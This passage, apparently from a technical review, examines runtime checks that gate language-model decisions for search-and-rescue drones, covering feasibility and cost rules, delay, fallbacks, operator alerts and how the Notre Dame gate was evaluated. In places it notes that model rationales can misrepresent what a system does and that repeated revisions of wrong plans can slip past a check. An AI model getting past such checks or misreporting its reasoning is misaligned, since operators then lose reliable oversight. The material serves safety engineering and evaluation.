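The guarantee also assumes that obstacles stay still, that the robot senses all of them instantly, that disturbances never exceed a known limit, and that the robot can brake to a stop within a fixed number of steps and remain there. Some of these assumptions are doubtful even in the simulation. In the house environment, the laser scanner took 19 readings across 90 degrees, or one every 5 degrees. At 2 metres, neighbouring readings are about 17 centimetres apart, so a chair leg could fall between them. The JetRacer drove in a laboratory where ten motion-capture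 cameras tracked its position precisely.

A drone on a mountainside can hover, but a strong gust may push it further than the recorded disturbances suggest, and birds and other drones move around it. Hafez and colleagues point to existing methods that also calculate where moving obstacles could go. With these methods, the forbidden region grows with every second the filter looks ahead, so few of a drone's plans may pass the filter in crowded air.

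Reachability analysis and temporal logic complement each other. Temporal logic can express rules that don't involve distances, such as requiring the drone to photograph a clue before it leaves. Reachability analysis can show that the drone will drift into a tree while taking the photograph, which that rule doesn't cover. Neither can identify a danger that nobody has described. Kim and colleagues point out that filters on movement need unsafe regions defined in advance.

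### A plan that obeys every rule

A search planner can waste an entire flight without breaking a rule. If a region has 40 named areas and three are in restricted airspace, the airspace rule excludes those three and allows the other 37, whether an area has a 40% chance of containing the missing man or a 0.1% chance. If GPT-4o chooses one of those 37 because of a path it has invented, the automaton and the reachability filter will both accept the plan.

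Engineers could write some of the evidence into a rule, for example

$$G\,(\text{search}(k) \Rightarrow \text{reachable}(k))$$

Here reachable(*k*) means that the missing man could have walked to area *k* by now, so the drone may search only areas within his range. An automaton can enforce this rule, but it needs the lost-person model to evaluate reachable(*k*), and someone has to choose the cut-off. A strict cut-off could exclude the area where he is, while a loose one would admit dozens of areas and leave the choice among them unchecked.

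Probabilistic versions of temporal logic, which Tumova and colleagues also describe, can set limits on probabilities, such as keeping the chance of entering the airspace below 1%, instead of treating every condition as true or false. A rescue team could use one to require a minimum probability for any area the drone searches, but the team would still need a probability map to provide each area's value.

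## Counting the cost in energy and time

A minimum probability doesn't settle whether a search is worth making, because the same area may be two minutes from one drone and twenty from another. A check on cost has to answer three questions:

- Can the drone do the task and return? This is *feasibility*.
- Is the task worth more than what the drone would otherwise do with the time? The value of what it gives up is the *opportunity cost*.
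- Will the decision still be valid when the check finishes? This depends on *delay*.

### The two Notre Dame rules

Alarcón Granadeno and colleagues describe the Mission Cost Evaluator as a simple heuristic program that checks whether a task's time and power use are within acceptable thresholds. They expect it to matter most when a drone spots a clue from a distance, since flying there may use a lot of time and power. In such cases, it could replace the probability check's approval with an alert to a human.

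The text of their paper gives no formula or threshold values for the evaluator. The group considers the evaluator easy to build and validate, so they left it out of their experiment and concentrated on the lost-person model.

CAIRN, the group's 2025 system, compares cost with benefit. In Cleland-Huang and colleagues' example, a drone detects a red object in a tree. The image is blurry and shows only part of the object, but the language-model pipeline concludes that it could be the missing child's red hat. A detour to inspect it would take about two minutes, so the drone goes without asking. If the cost were too high for the likely benefit, the drone would queue the image and position, and an operator or the mission planner could assign the inspection to any available drone.

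The dividing line is a "predefined threshold", but Cleland-Huang and colleagues don't give its value or explain how the software weighs minutes against a grade such as "high". These choices matter because inspections use flight time. In their account of the simulated search, the system sends a drone to inspect a red object in a tree even though this would take ten minutes, and the object turns out to be irrelevant. The group has flight-tested its onboard computer on two aircraft that can fly for 40 and 60 minutes, so ten minutes is a quarter of a flight for one and a sixth for the other.

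In the example with the two-minute detour, the pipeline also seems to estimate how long the detour will take. Conventional software would do this better, because it can calculate flight time from distance, speed and wind. A language model that can invent a path can also underestimate how long a flight takes.

The two rules would give different results for some plans. With a simple 15-minute limit, the Mission Cost Evaluator would flag a 20-minute search of the best area on the map and accept a 14-minute search of a poor one. The probability check would then have to stop the shorter search. CAIRN's rule could accept the longer search because of its higher benefit, but it relies on an estimate of that benefit, and the estimate may be wrong.

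### Getting there and back

A feasibility check needs only addition. The drone can take the task if

$$t_{\text{out}} + t_{\text{search}} + t_{\text{back}} + t_{\text{reserve}} \le t_{\text{battery}}$$

Suppose two drones each have 30 minutes of battery left, and the model proposes sending the one that found the clue. The other drone is closer to the proposed area and has a closer landing site.

| Minutes | Drone that found the clue | Nearer drone |
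|---|---|---|
| Flight out | 10 | 4 |
| Search | 8 | 8 |
| Flight back | 12 | 9 |
| Reserve | 5 | 5 |
| Total | 35 | 26 |
| Outcome | refuse | allow |

The safety envelope enforces the reserve as a hard limit, so the drone that found the clue would get home even without a feasibility check. But it would spend a total of 22 minutes flying there and back, and could search for only three. The check prevents that waste by refusing the task before the drone sets off. It can also pass the task to the nearer drone, or offer the operator a three-minute search if no other drone is free.

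In the broken-glasses example, the input to the Notre Dame triager lists three drones with 30, 10 and 35 minutes of flight time. The model may take those figures into account, but nothing guarantees that it adds up the flight times correctly, whereas a few lines of ordinary code can guarantee a correct total.

The inputs to this calculation are uncertain. The nearer drone has four minutes to spare, but a headwind that made its return flight 50% longer would add 4.5 minutes. Climbing and flying into the wind also use more energy per minute, so "30 minutes of battery" is only an approximation. A cautious check would use a pessimistic estimate for the flight home, since the drone can't cut that flight short.

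### Energy in other systems' checks

Published checks on language models' flight plans tend to cover where the drone goes but not how much energy it uses. In *PEACE*, Uysal, Kehrer and Panichella (2026) describe a system in which a language model writes a whole mission as a list of commands. Separate software checks each movement command against an altitude band and a geofence around the take-off point. It adjusts altitudes that are out of range and aborts commands that would cross the geofence, after which the model may try a new plan.

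The fence is centred on the take-off point, so it limits how far the drone can get from home but not how long it flies. A plan to circle inside the fence for an hour would pass both tests, even on a drone with 20 minutes of battery.

*Reachability-based Temporal Logic Verification for Reliable LLM-guided Human-Autonomy Teaming* (2026) comes closer to a feasibility check. Language models translate a mission into signal temporal logic, and conventional software calculates whether the vehicle could carry it out on a map with obstacles. In one scenario, the software correctly found a mission infeasible, which exposed a flaw in the model's translation. The method can test each part of a mission separately, but parts that are possible alone may be impossible together. For example, a drone with 15 usable minutes of battery can do either of two ten-minute tasks but not both, so a check has to add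 up the battery use of the whole plan.

Other work measures energy or sets a limit on it. *Chat with UAV* (2025) estimates the energy used by language-model-planned flights in a simulator, and calls a task unreasonable if it takes excessively long, even if the drone completes it. The estimate is used to compare planning methods after the flight, not to stop a wasteful plan beforehand. *Safe and Economical UAV Trajectory Planning in Low-Altitude Airspace* (2025), which combines a language model with reinforcement learning, defines quantities that a gate would also need, namely a maximum energy for each data-collection task and separate energy figures for flying and hovering.

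Tsai and Hariri's mission check for simulated cars includes a fuel budget, but the faulty commands in their tests didn't come from a language model. The two Notre Dame rules therefore seem unusual in applying a cost check to a language model's decisions. Neither is described in enough detail for another team to reproduce it.

### What the search displaces

A feasible search may still be a poor choice if the drone could do something better. Search theory offers a simple way to compare options. Let *p* be the chance that the person is in an area, *d* the chance that the drone detects someone who is there, and *t* the total time the task takes, including travel. The chance of success per minute is

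$$v = \frac{p\,d}{t}$$

Suppose a nearby area has a 10% chance of containing the person and takes 12 minutes, while a distant one has a 15% chance and takes 30 minutes. In either area, the drone has an 80% chance of detecting the person if they are there. The nearby search adds 0.10 × 0.8 / 12, or about 0.67 percentage points per minute, to the chance of finding the person, and the distant one adds 0.40. The nearby area is the better choice even though the person is less likely to be there.

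This comparison assumes that the drone has a use for the time it saves. The distant search has a 12% chance of finding the person, while the nearby one has an 8% chance and leaves 18 minutes to spare. Unless the drone can use those 18 minutes to add at least 4 percentage points, the distant search is better. The formula also treats finding the person after five minutes and after thirty as equally good, which would be wrong for a child in cold water.

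The same method shows why the length of CAIRN's detour matters. Inspecting a red object may show the drone where to look for the girl. Suppose the object has a 10% chance of being her hat, and that confirming this would raise the chance of finding her on this flight by 30 percentage points. The inspection is then worth 3 points on average. If the drone would otherwise gain 0.67 points per minute by searching, the detour is worthwhile only if it takes less than 4.5 minutes. A two-minute detour would give up 1.3 points, and a ten-minute detour would give up 6.7.

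### When the benefit is wrong

The energy and time a flight needs are calculated from distances and battery readings, but its benefit depends on the probability map. A misjudged clue can therefore make a flight look worthwhile even when it uses a lot of energy and time.

Suppose a drone spots a glove in the distant area. A genuine glove would raise the chance that the person is there from 15% to 40% and lower the chances for the other areas in proportion. The table weights that change by the chance that the glove is genuine.

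| Chance the glove is genuine | Nearby area: probability | Nearby area: points per minute | Distant area: probability | Distant area: points per minute | Better search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No glove found | 10% | 0.67 | 15% | 0.40 | nearby |
| 20% | 9.4% | 0.63 | 20% | 0.53 | nearby |
| 80% | 7.6% | 0.51 | 35% | 0.93 | distant |

The two searches are equally good when the glove has about a 31% chance of being genuine. If the true chance is 20% but the software treats a "high" grade as 80%, it will do the arithmetic correctly and still send the drone on the 30-minute flight, which is the worse search. It may also report a large expected benefit.

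A simple limit on energy and time is less vulnerable to this error, because it doesn't use the relevance grade. A rescue team could apply both rules and let a drone act alone only if the expected benefit is high enough and the flight is short. A long flight with a high expected benefit would go to an operator, who could look at the glove.

### How long the check takes

The check also adds time to the pipeline's roughly 12 seconds per clue. Alarcón Granadeno and colleagues report that the lost-person model, running on a server, took from 3 seconds for a region of about 1 square kilometre to a minute for one of about 66 square kilometres. If the software has to recalculate the whole map after a clue, the pipeline and the model together take 15 to 72 seconds.

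CAIRN, the older system, was much slower. Each stage that used GPT-4o took 30 to 45 seconds. Each clue in the simulation went through five such stages, so a decision took 2.5 to 3.75 minutes if the stages ran one after another. Analysing the red object could therefore take longer than the two-minute detour to inspect it.

Flight control works on a very different time scale. The small vision-language policy in *GRaD-Nav++* (2025) runs on the drone's own computer as part of a system that updates its commands 25 times a second. The table shows how far a drone flying at 10 metres per second travels in each of these times.

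| Process | Time | Distance flown |
|---|---|---|
| One control update, GRaD-Nav++ | 0.04 s | 0.4 m |
| Lost-person model, about 1 km² | 3 s | 30 m |
| Notre Dame pipeline, one clue | 12 s | 120 m |
| Lost-person model, about 66 km² | 60 s | 600 m |
| CAIRN, five stages | 150–225 s | 1.5–2.25 km |

Whether a delay matters depends on the decision. A lost person walking at 1 metre per second moves 72 metres in 72 seconds, which will rarely change the best area to search. The estimated detour time goes out of date sooner because the drone keeps moving. If the drone flies straight along a trail for the 3.75 minutes that CAIRN may need, it must fly 3.75 minutes back to the object and another 3.75 to resume its search, so a two-minute detour becomes 9.5 minutes. If it hovers instead, the wait and the detour take 5.75 minutes in total. A drone sweeping back and forth over a small area stays close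 to the object, so it can keep searching while it waits and add little time to the detour.

The battery also drains while the software runs. The nearer drone in the feasibility example needed 26 of its 30 minutes. After a delay of 3.75 minutes it has 26.25 left, which is just enough if it is still the same distance away. If an operator then takes another minute to approve the plan, it no longer has enough. The check should use the battery level and position that the drone will have when the answer arrives. The drone should also repeat the calculation just before it leaves, since this takes almost no time.

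Decisions near people go out of date within seconds. Cai and colleagues tested four small language models in their landing system on a laptop. The fastest took 1.45 seconds from receiving sensor data to publishing its answer, and 94% of landings succeeded. The slowest took 2.25 seconds, and 60% succeeded, a drop they attribute to the delay. Someone walking at 1.4 metres per second covers 2.0 metres in 1.45 seconds and 3.2 metres in 2.25 seconds, which is more than the 3-metre safety buffer the system gives as an example for pedestrians.

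Delay probably wasn't the only cause, because a model that took 1.89 seconds landed successfully 82% of the time, while a faster one, at 1.51 seconds, succeeded 70% of the time. The paper's text also gives shorter times for these two models than its table does, so the results are weak evidence about how much each tenth of a second matters.

### Running the models on board

A drone that may lose its radio link needs to run its models on board, where computing power is limited. In *Cloud, Edge, or Split?*, Azimi, Farahani and colleagues (2026) timed SmolVLM-256M, a very small vision-language model, on an NVIDIA Jetson, a type of computer that many drones carry. One answer took about 2.76 seconds on the Jetson and 0.72 seconds on a server. When the Jetson processed the image and the server wrote the answer, the total time was 2.09 seconds.

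These times exclude sending the data, which can change which arrangement is fastest. The researchers used a recording of a mobile connection whose speed averaged 2.1 megabits per second in its worst stretch and 43.5 in a moderate one. A one-megabyte photograph would take about 3.8 seconds to send at the lower speed, making the server slower than the Jetson, but 0.2 seconds at the higher one. Splitting the work between the Jetson and the server doesn't necessarily reduce the amount of data sent. For a square image, the Jetson would send about 627,000 numbers, or 1.25 megabytes at two bytes each, which is more than the photograph. Azimi and colleagues conclude that no arrangement is best in all conditions.

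SmolVLM-256M is far smaller than the models planners usually use. *A Hierarchical Onboard Vision-Language-Navigation Framework for Aerial Robots in Complex Environments* (2026) reports speeds for larger models on a Jetson Orin NX, the module in the Notre Dame drones. The last column shows the time to generate a short rationale of 100 tokens, calculated from the measured speeds.

| Model size (parameters) | Seconds per token before optimisation | Seconds per token after optimisation | Seconds for 100 tokens |
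|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion | 0.227 | 0.032 | 3.2 |
| 4 billion | 0.508 | 0.062 | 6.2 |
| 7 billion | – | 0.110 | 11.0 |

*VLA-AN* (2025) gives the same speed for a 7-billion-parameter model, so the two papers may be reporting a single measurement.

If each of the four stages in the Notre Dame pipeline generated 100 tokens, the largest of these models would need 44 seconds just to generate them, compared with about 12 seconds for the whole pipeline with GPT-4o. The 2-billion-parameter model would need about 13 seconds, but it would probably make more mistakes, as SPINE's small onboard model did.

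A drone also takes longer to react than its model's speed suggests. The timings in *LiteVLA-H* (2026) exclude the camera's exposure, the transfer of sensor data, the flight controller's schedule, and the time the motors and airframe need to respond. These delays matter little when a drone is choosing a search area, but they could determine whether it avoids a branch.

Computing uses little energy compared with flying. *Seeing at the Edge* (2026) measured a 2-billion-parameter vision-language model on two small computers, a Raspberry Pi 5 and a Jetson Orin Nano. One answer used between about 40 and 212 joules, depending on the set-up. A drone that needs 500 watts to stay in the air uses 212 joules in less than half a second, and 6,000 joules if it hovers for 12 seconds while it waits for the pipeline. A faster model could therefore save energy when a drone has to wait in the air, even if the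 model uses several times as much energy per answer.

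## What happens when a decision is not accepted

A check limits harm only if the drone has an acceptable alternative to the rejected decision. Hovering uses energy, flying home abandons the search, and continuing may be what the check was meant to prevent.

### Five outcomes

Alarcón Granadeno and colleagues formally define a gate that either lets a decision go ahead or makes the system "defer, revise, or escalate", but the gate they built returns only accept, alert or reject. A fuller design has five outcomes, shown here for the plan to search near the broken glasses.

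| Outcome | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Accept | The machine carries out the decision unchanged. | The drone flies to Trail-10. |
| Revise | The planner changes the decision, and the check examines the new version. | The planner drops Lake-5 and resubmits the list. |
| Defer to a human | A person approves, changes or cancels the decision. | An operator looks at the photograph and chooses Trail-11. |
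| Reject | The software discards the decision. | Nobody searches near the glasses. |
| Fall back | The machine adopts a behaviour that doesn't depend on the decision. | The drone keeps searching its present area. |

Falling back usually accompanies revision, deferral or rejection, because each of them leaves the machine without an approved new task.

The number of revision attempts needs a limit. If each wrong version of a plan has an independent 10% chance of passing the check, a planner that submits five wrong versions has a 41% chance of getting at least one accepted.

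A system that rejects decisions needs a rule for who is told about them, because if nobody sees a rejected plan, a good lead can be lost without anyone knowing it existed. The Notre Dame paper is unclear about whether a person sees rejected decisions. Its gate has separate "alert" and "reject" outcomes, but its conclusion describes automatic human review for decisions that fall outside the model's expectations.

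### Why stopping is not always safe

While an operator considers a plan, the Notre Dame drone continues its current task. This is usually sensible, since the mission planner had a reason to assign that task and the drone may still find the person. But continuing would be dangerous for a drone descending towards a roof where the check has detected possible people.

When a decision is not accepted, a wheeled robot can often stop. A fixed-wing drone can't hover, and a multirotor drone can hover only while its battery lasts. The multirotor may also be hovering in smoke or in the path of a rescue helicopter.

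In *Fly0*'s real flights, the drone's fallback depended on how long it had gone without a valid answer. It kept flying towards its last confirmed target position until that position was 4 seconds old, then hovered. If the model service was unavailable for more than 10 seconds, the drone flew home or landed. Alarcón Granadeno and colleagues don't describe a similar time limit for an operator who never replies.

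Stopping is often the wrong response even on water, where it is easier. *Foundation models on the bridge* (Christensen, Tufte and colleagues, 2025) studied what a small autonomous boat should do between an alert and a person taking over. At least 11 people rated the possible manoeuvres in each of 40 harbour scenes, which involved a fire, a diver's flag, a person in the water or an unusual sign. Holding position was acceptable to at least 60% of the raters in only 45% of the scenes. The true share may be lower, because the researchers counted a rater who accepted nothing as choosing to hold position.

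GPT-5 also chose from short routes that other software had already confined to open water. Its choice was acceptable in 68% of the 40 scenes, a sample small enough that the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 52% to 80%. In a simulation of the ten fire scenes, its choices took the boat an average of 3.5 metres further from the fire within a minute, while keeping to the original course took it 4.3 metres closer.

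GPT-5 typically took 16 seconds to choose a fallback, and a slower setting took about 30 seconds in the harbour trials. The boat therefore needs a safe way to wait for its fallback, and a moving drone needs one even more.

### Keeping a recovery route open

Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues (2024), in *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models*, addressed this problem with a system called AESOP. It works as follows:

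1. An object detector lists what the camera shows, and a small model converts the list into an *embedding*, a set of numbers that represents its meaning. Software compares the embedding with those from earlier safe flights. An unusually poor match counts as an anomaly.
2. An anomaly triggers a larger language model, which decides whether the drone can carry on or should go to one of several recovery regions, such as an open field.
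3. While the language model reasons, the drone flies a path from which it can still reach every recovery region on offer.
4. When the answer arrives, the drone resumes its task or goes to the chosen region.

The third step relies on planning several routes at once. Let *K* be the longest time the language model may take, measured in control steps. The planner computes a route to each recovery region and requires all of them to begin with the same *K* commands:

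$$u^{i}_{k} = u^{j}_{k} \quad \text{for every pair of routes } i, j \text{ and every step } k < K$$

The routes separate only after this shared part, so the drone can fly it before it has an answer. The planner keeps at least one recovery route available even before any alarm.

AESOP's drone tends to slow down after an alarm because it could otherwise overshoot a safe field while waiting for the language model. Suppose a drone flying at 10 metres per second brakes at 2.5 metres per second squared, so it needs 20 metres to stop. The last safe field ends 30 metres ahead, and the language model takes 1.5 seconds to respond. If the drone keeps flying at full speed while it waits, it will have only 15 metres left when the model responds and will overshoot the field. If it starts braking at once, it will have about 18 metres left and need about 8 metres to stop.

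In 500 simulated scenarios, a drone using AESOP always reached the region the language model had chosen. An earlier method that planned recovery routes but ignored the model's delay succeeded 23% of the time, and a planner that looked for a route only after detecting danger succeeded 15% of the time. The comparison doesn't test whether the model chose the right region.

The guarantee also fails if the answer comes late. The simulation allowed 1.5 seconds, but GPT-4 took an average of 18.9 seconds when the researchers queried it from a drone's onboard computer and had it reason step by step. GPT-3.5 Turbo took 3.1 seconds, which made AESOP practical, and the researchers used that model in their flights. It made more mistakes than GPT-4 in a written test about air taxis, choosing a fallback for 82% of dangerous anomalies and 28% of harmless ones, compared with 89% and 10% for GPT-4.

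This trade-off is less severe with newer models. When Christensen and colleagues rated models' understanding of the harbour scenes from 0 to 1, GPT-4.1 scored 0.83 in 5.7 seconds. GPT-5 with its longest reasoning scored 0.87 in 59 seconds, but the difference in scores is small enough to be due to chance.

In one of the flight tests, a drone was due to land on a red box when its detector flagged a keyboard on the ground, an object it had not seen before. GPT-3.5 Turbo correctly decided that the landing could continue, so the false alarm delayed the landing by a few seconds and didn't involve a person.

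### Preparing landing sites in advance

AESOP's engineers chose its recovery regions in advance, but an open field may be full of people when the drone needs it. *Drones that Think on their Feet* (2025) criticises earlier recovery methods for this reason and has a vision-language model choose a landing place during the emergency. However, the drone then has to wait for the model when delay is dangerous.

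*Real-Time Out-of-Distribution Failure Prevention via Multi-Modal Reasoning* (Ganai, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) presents FORTRESS, a system that instead does the slow work during normal flight. It periodically prompts a vision-language model to point to places that fit a description, such as "empty, horizontal building roofs", and stores their coordinates. Another model lists general dangers, such as being near a person or a source of heat. The software then uses descriptions of safe scenes to set a limit on how closely a new scene may resemble each danger.

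When an alarm sounds, the software loads the stored sites, marks dangerous areas around them and plans a route. If it can't find a safe route to one site, it tries another.

| Step | Average time | When it runs |
|---|---|---|
| Find possible landing sites | 5.82 s | before an alarm |
| List dangers (fastest model tested) | 3.68 s | before an alarm |
| Calibrate the danger test (faster of two models) | 3.91 s | before an alarm |
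| Apply the danger test | 0.011 s | after an alarm |
| Plan a route | 1.28 s | after an alarm |

A drone flying at 10 metres per second would cover about 13 metres during the two steps that follow an alarm. If it instead ran all five steps in sequence after the alarm, it would cover about 147 metres.

In simulation, FORTRESS found safe plans for landing on roofs more than 90% of the time. Ganai and colleagues compared it with a version of AESOP that used the same method to find sites but avoided only physical collisions. Some of that version's plans led to roofs with a fire engine or a party on them. Another planner kept 4 metres away from every object it detected, dangerous or not, so it often found no route and had no fallback.

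The accuracy of FORTRESS depends heavily on which embedding model it uses to compare scenes with dangers. With Voyage AI's model, accuracy averaged over safe and unsafe scenes was 97% on invented boat scenes but 73% on data from a real walking robot. With Qwen2, it was 72% on the boat scenes and 90% on the robot data. A team would therefore have to test embedding models on data from its own drone.

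A stored site can also become unsafe after the model has chosen it. FORTRESS rechecks the surroundings as the drone approaches and can switch to another site, but it uses fixed-size avoidance zones and doesn't account for wind.

The Notre Dame drone would also need a fallback of this kind, because it might have to abandon a landing. Its rule of continuing the current search only covers abandoning a plan.

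### Asking a person

The right person to ask depends on the question. One of CAIRN's stages lists tasks for people, such as approving a flight into prohibited airspace, which a drone operator may have no authority to do. A relative may be the best person to say whether a pair of glasses belongs to the missing man.

Alarcón Granadeno and colleagues recommend measurable thresholds for when to involve a person and short, actionable reasons for each request. In five sessions with a real boat and a diver's flag, Christensen and colleagues tested what operators needed. Operators had to divide their attention between a map and the camera view, so they wanted the hazard and the planned route drawn on the camera image. They preferred short text and wanted to know when the system had last detected the hazard and who was in control.

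A written reason can also make a bad decision look sound. In the lowest-scoring quarter of answers about the harbour scenes, models averaged 0.16 out of 1 for recognising the hazard but 0.33 for proposing a suitable action. Some recommended slowing down or keeping clear without noticing the diver's flag. In their paper on generalist robots, Sinha and colleagues similarly warn that a robot's stated reasoning can differ from what it does. An operator reviewing the search near the broken glasses should therefore get the photograph and the map as well as GPT-4o's rationale. The photograph would show whether the dirt path exists.

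Operators also need enough time to respond. Christensen and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Veitch and colleagues in which people did worse when supervising three vessels than one, and in which having 20 seconds to respond instead of 60 materially affected the outcome. A lack of decision-support tools made both problems worse. They also cite early results from automated river vessels, where an operator could need more than 20 seconds to take control even in simplified situations. They know of no published demonstration that one person can reliably supervise several vessels in realistic conditions.

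Drone operators may do better than boat operators because approving a search area is easier than steering a boat out of danger. But they may do worse if a rescue team has more drones to supervise than a control room has boats.

### The arithmetic of alerts

Suppose a planner makes 1,000 decisions, of which 50 are wrong. A check catches 90% of the wrong decisions and also flags 10% of the 950 sound ones, which is close to GPT-4's performance on the air-taxi anomalies. The check raises 45 + 95 = 140 alerts, of which only 32% are actual errors. The 860 decisions it accepts include 5 errors.

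Improving the planner makes each alert less informative. The table keeps the same check and changes only how often the planner is wrong.

| Wrong decisions per 1,000 | Alerts | Real alerts | Share of alerts that are real | Missed errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 260 | 180 | 69% | 20 |
| 50 | 140 | 45 | 32% | 5 |
| 10 | 108 | 9 | 8% | 1 |

With the best of these planners, an operator who approved every flagged plan would be right 92% of the time. Being right so often encourages *automation bias*, the habit of accepting a machine's suggestion without checking it. The check would then achieve nothing, because the wrong plans it flagged would still go ahead.

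Even a partly inattentive operator can let many errors through. Suppose the check flags 45 of 50 wrong plans and misses the other 5. If the operator approves 30% of the flagged plans, 13.5 more get through on average, for a total of 18.5. Raising the share of errors the check catches to 95% would lower the total to about 16.8, while getting the operator to approve only 10% of the flagged wrong plans would lower it to 9.5. In this example, showing the operator a clearer photograph could therefore prevent more errors than improving the lost-person model.

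Overload can build up suddenly. Suppose each drone makes a decision every three minutes, 14% of decisions cause an alert, and an operator needs an average of one minute to review each. If alerts arrive at random and review times vary widely, the average wait before a review starts is

$$W = \frac{b}{1-b}\,m$$

Here *b* is the share of the operator's time that reviews take up, and *m* is the average review time.

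| Drones | Alerts per hour | Operator's time taken up | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 20 | 33% | 29 seconds |
| 14 | 39 | 65% | 1.9 minutes |
| 20 | 56 | 93% | 14 minutes |

Going from 14 drones to 20 increases the number of alerts by less than half but makes the wait about seven times as long. In practice, alerts would also arrive in bursts, since a fog bank could trigger alerts from every drone at once.

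### Does caution cancel the benefit?

A team uses autonomous drones so that people don't have to direct each one. If a strict check sends most plans to an operator, the team gets little of that benefit for its money. Some evidence supports this objection to strict checks. ProbGuard's strictest setting prevented most of the tasks that would otherwise have been completed, along with the unsafe runs, and the planner that avoided every object often had nowhere to land.

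One option is to match the level of review to the possible harm. Suppose half of the 140 flagged decisions, including half of the wrong ones, are searches that take less than three minutes. If the drones carry out these searches and only notify the operator, the operator has 70 fewer decisions to review, which saves 70 minutes. About 23 of the searches will be wrong, wasting at most 68 minutes of flight time across all 1,000 decisions. This trade-off is reasonable if a wrong search only wastes time, but not if the drone might fly low over a crowd.

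Drones can also shorten the wait for an operator by asking fewer and simpler questions. In CAIRN, a drone that finds a clue can do nothing, change its own behaviour, ask the other drones for help or defer to a person. A drone that sees a backpack at a trailhead first takes a closer look, which may settle the matter without a person. If the drone does need to ask, an operator can answer "was he wearing gloves?" faster than they can review a whole plan. Cutting the average review from 60 seconds to 10 would reduce the wait with 20 drones from 14 minutes to about 2 seconds. However, an operator can also answer a quick question without thinking about it.

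Sinha and colleagues suggest that AESOP could learn from anomalies its language model has judged harmless, so that the same object doesn't trigger the model twice. This would save time, but if the model once judged a dangerous object harmless, that object would no longer raise an alarm.

Better fallbacks lower the cost of each false alarm, which lets a team keep a stricter check. Let *P* be the chance that a plan is wrong, *L* the loss from carrying out a wrong plan instead of falling back, and *F* the loss from falling back when the plan was sound. Blocking the plan is better on average when

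$$P > \frac{F}{F+L}$$

If a wrong search wastes 20 minutes and the only fallback is to fly home, which also wastes 20, the check should block plans that are more than 50% likely to be wrong. If the drone can instead continue a useful search and lose only 5 minutes, the threshold falls to 20%. If it loses only 1 minute, the threshold falls to about 5%.

But *F* grows while the drone waits. Continuing the search for 30 seconds does little harm, but after 14 minutes the drone may have finished the area and used the charge it needed to follow the clue. An unanswered request should therefore have a deadline, after which the drone takes a closer look, passes the task to another drone or alerts a second operator.

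## Testing and assuring the check itself

A rescue team needs to know how often its check is wrong to set sensible deadlines and thresholds. The *missed-error rate* is the share of wrong decisions that the check accepts. The *false-alarm rate* is the share of sound decisions that it blocks or sends to a person. Someone has to establish which decisions were wrong before either rate can be calculated.

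### The Notre Dame experiment

Alarcón Granadeno and colleagues tested their Cognition Envelope on ten written search missions, or vignettes. Three team members who had not worked on the clue pipeline or the lost-person model wrote the vignettes. They chose five past searches, in Illinois, Washington, Colorado, Arkansas and California, and wrote two vignettes for each region, one based on reports of the real search and one hypothetical. The reports often lacked details such as clothing and weather, so the writers added plausible ones.

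Each mission has seven tests.

| Test | Clue and conditions |
|---|---|
| T0 | A relevant clue within the person's expected range, such as the three-year-old's red mittens |
| T1 | The same clue, but blurred, partly hidden or damaged |
| T2 | An irrelevant object, such as an old boot |
| T3 | The original clue, with changes to the drones or the mission |
| T4 | The original clue, with changes to the weather or surroundings |
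| T5 and T6 | A clue far from the last known point |

The team ran every test with elapsed times of 10, 20, 40, 60 and 90 minutes, which makes 350 tests.

The pipeline classified 57 of 60 clues correctly and dismissed three relevant ones. When it judged a clue relevant, it proposed searches for the gate to examine. The table shows the gate's decisions when the software had not updated the probability map for the clue.

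| Clue location | Accepted | Sent to an operator | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearby (T0–T4) | 53% | 43% | 5% |
| Remote (T5 and T6) | 26% | 30% | 44% |

The first row adds up to 101% because of rounding. When the software updated the map before checking the plans, the gate accepted more of them in both groups. Alarcón Granadeno and colleagues show those results in a chart and don't give the percentages in their text. They also inspected the outcomes by hand and found that plans failed mainly because of distance from the last known point, too little elapsed time, and barriers such as rivers or cliffs.

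The paper's design has 350 tests, but its results cover 360, of which 240 involve nearby clues and 120 remote ones. The results may include a sixth elapsed time and leave out the irrelevant clue, which should produce no plan. Each mission would then have four nearby tests and two remote ones at each elapsed time, and ten missions at six elapsed times would give exactly 240 and 120. The extra time could be the one written into each mission, such as 180 minutes for the three-year-old, but the paper doesn't confirm this.

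### What the acceptance rates leave open

The gate rejected 44% of plans for remote clues and only 5% of plans for nearby ones, which shows that it responds to the evidence. The experiment had no independent standard for which plans were wrong, so the results don't show how many of those decisions were right.

In an invented example, two gates each check 100 plans for remote clues and accept 26, as the real gate did.

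| | Useful gate | Harmful gate |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong plans accepted | 2 | 20 |
| Wrong plans stopped | 68 | 10 |
| Sound plans accepted | 24 | 6 |
| Sound plans stopped | 6 | 64 |
| Missed-error rate | 3% | 67% |
| False-alarm rate | 20% | 91% |

The published percentages are consistent with either gate. Some of the plans for remote clues may have been right, because the clues in those tests matched the missing person. If the girl's mittens are found three kilometres away after ten minutes, somebody may have driven her there, and rejecting a search of the area could be a serious false alarm.

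The nearby group is also hard to interpret. The writers put those clues within the person's expected range, yet the gate stopped almost half the plans. Either the pipeline often proposed poor areas around good clues, or the gate often stopped good plans.

The test's design explains part of the difference between the groups. The writers placed the remote clues where the person was unlikely to have walked, and the lost-person model calculates how far a person could have walked. A much simpler program that refused any area beyond walking distance would probably have separated the groups too. Some of the nearby cases also look easy. In the Washington mission, the coordinates put the mittens about 90 metres from the last known point, a distance even a small child could cover in ten minutes.

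The experiment left out several parts of the system and its work:

- The cost check took no part.
- No drone flew, and the team didn't run complete missions in simulation.
- The clues were mostly personal items such as clothing, although one mission used campfire smoke. The results don't cover footprints, crushed grass or the sound of a phone.
- The pipeline used a model of the GPT-4 generation. A newer model would send the gate a different mixture of good and bad plans.

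In the abstract of their paper's first version, Alarcón Granadeno and colleagues promised to compare the correctness of the pipeline's decisions with and without the envelope, which would have required labels for correct and incorrect decisions. They presented the work in April 2026 at CAIN, a conference on AI engineering, and in the programme's abstract they promised only to assess the pipeline's decisions. In the paper, they reasonably call their results a proof of concept. But they also conclude that the experiment demonstrated effective detection of flawed or unsafe decisions, which it couldn't do without labels.

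### Finding out which plans are wrong

Search experts could label each plan as sound or wrong, using only the evidence available at the time and without knowing what the gate decided. The place where rescuers eventually found the person is not a good enough label, because luck can make a sensible search fail or a foolish one succeed.

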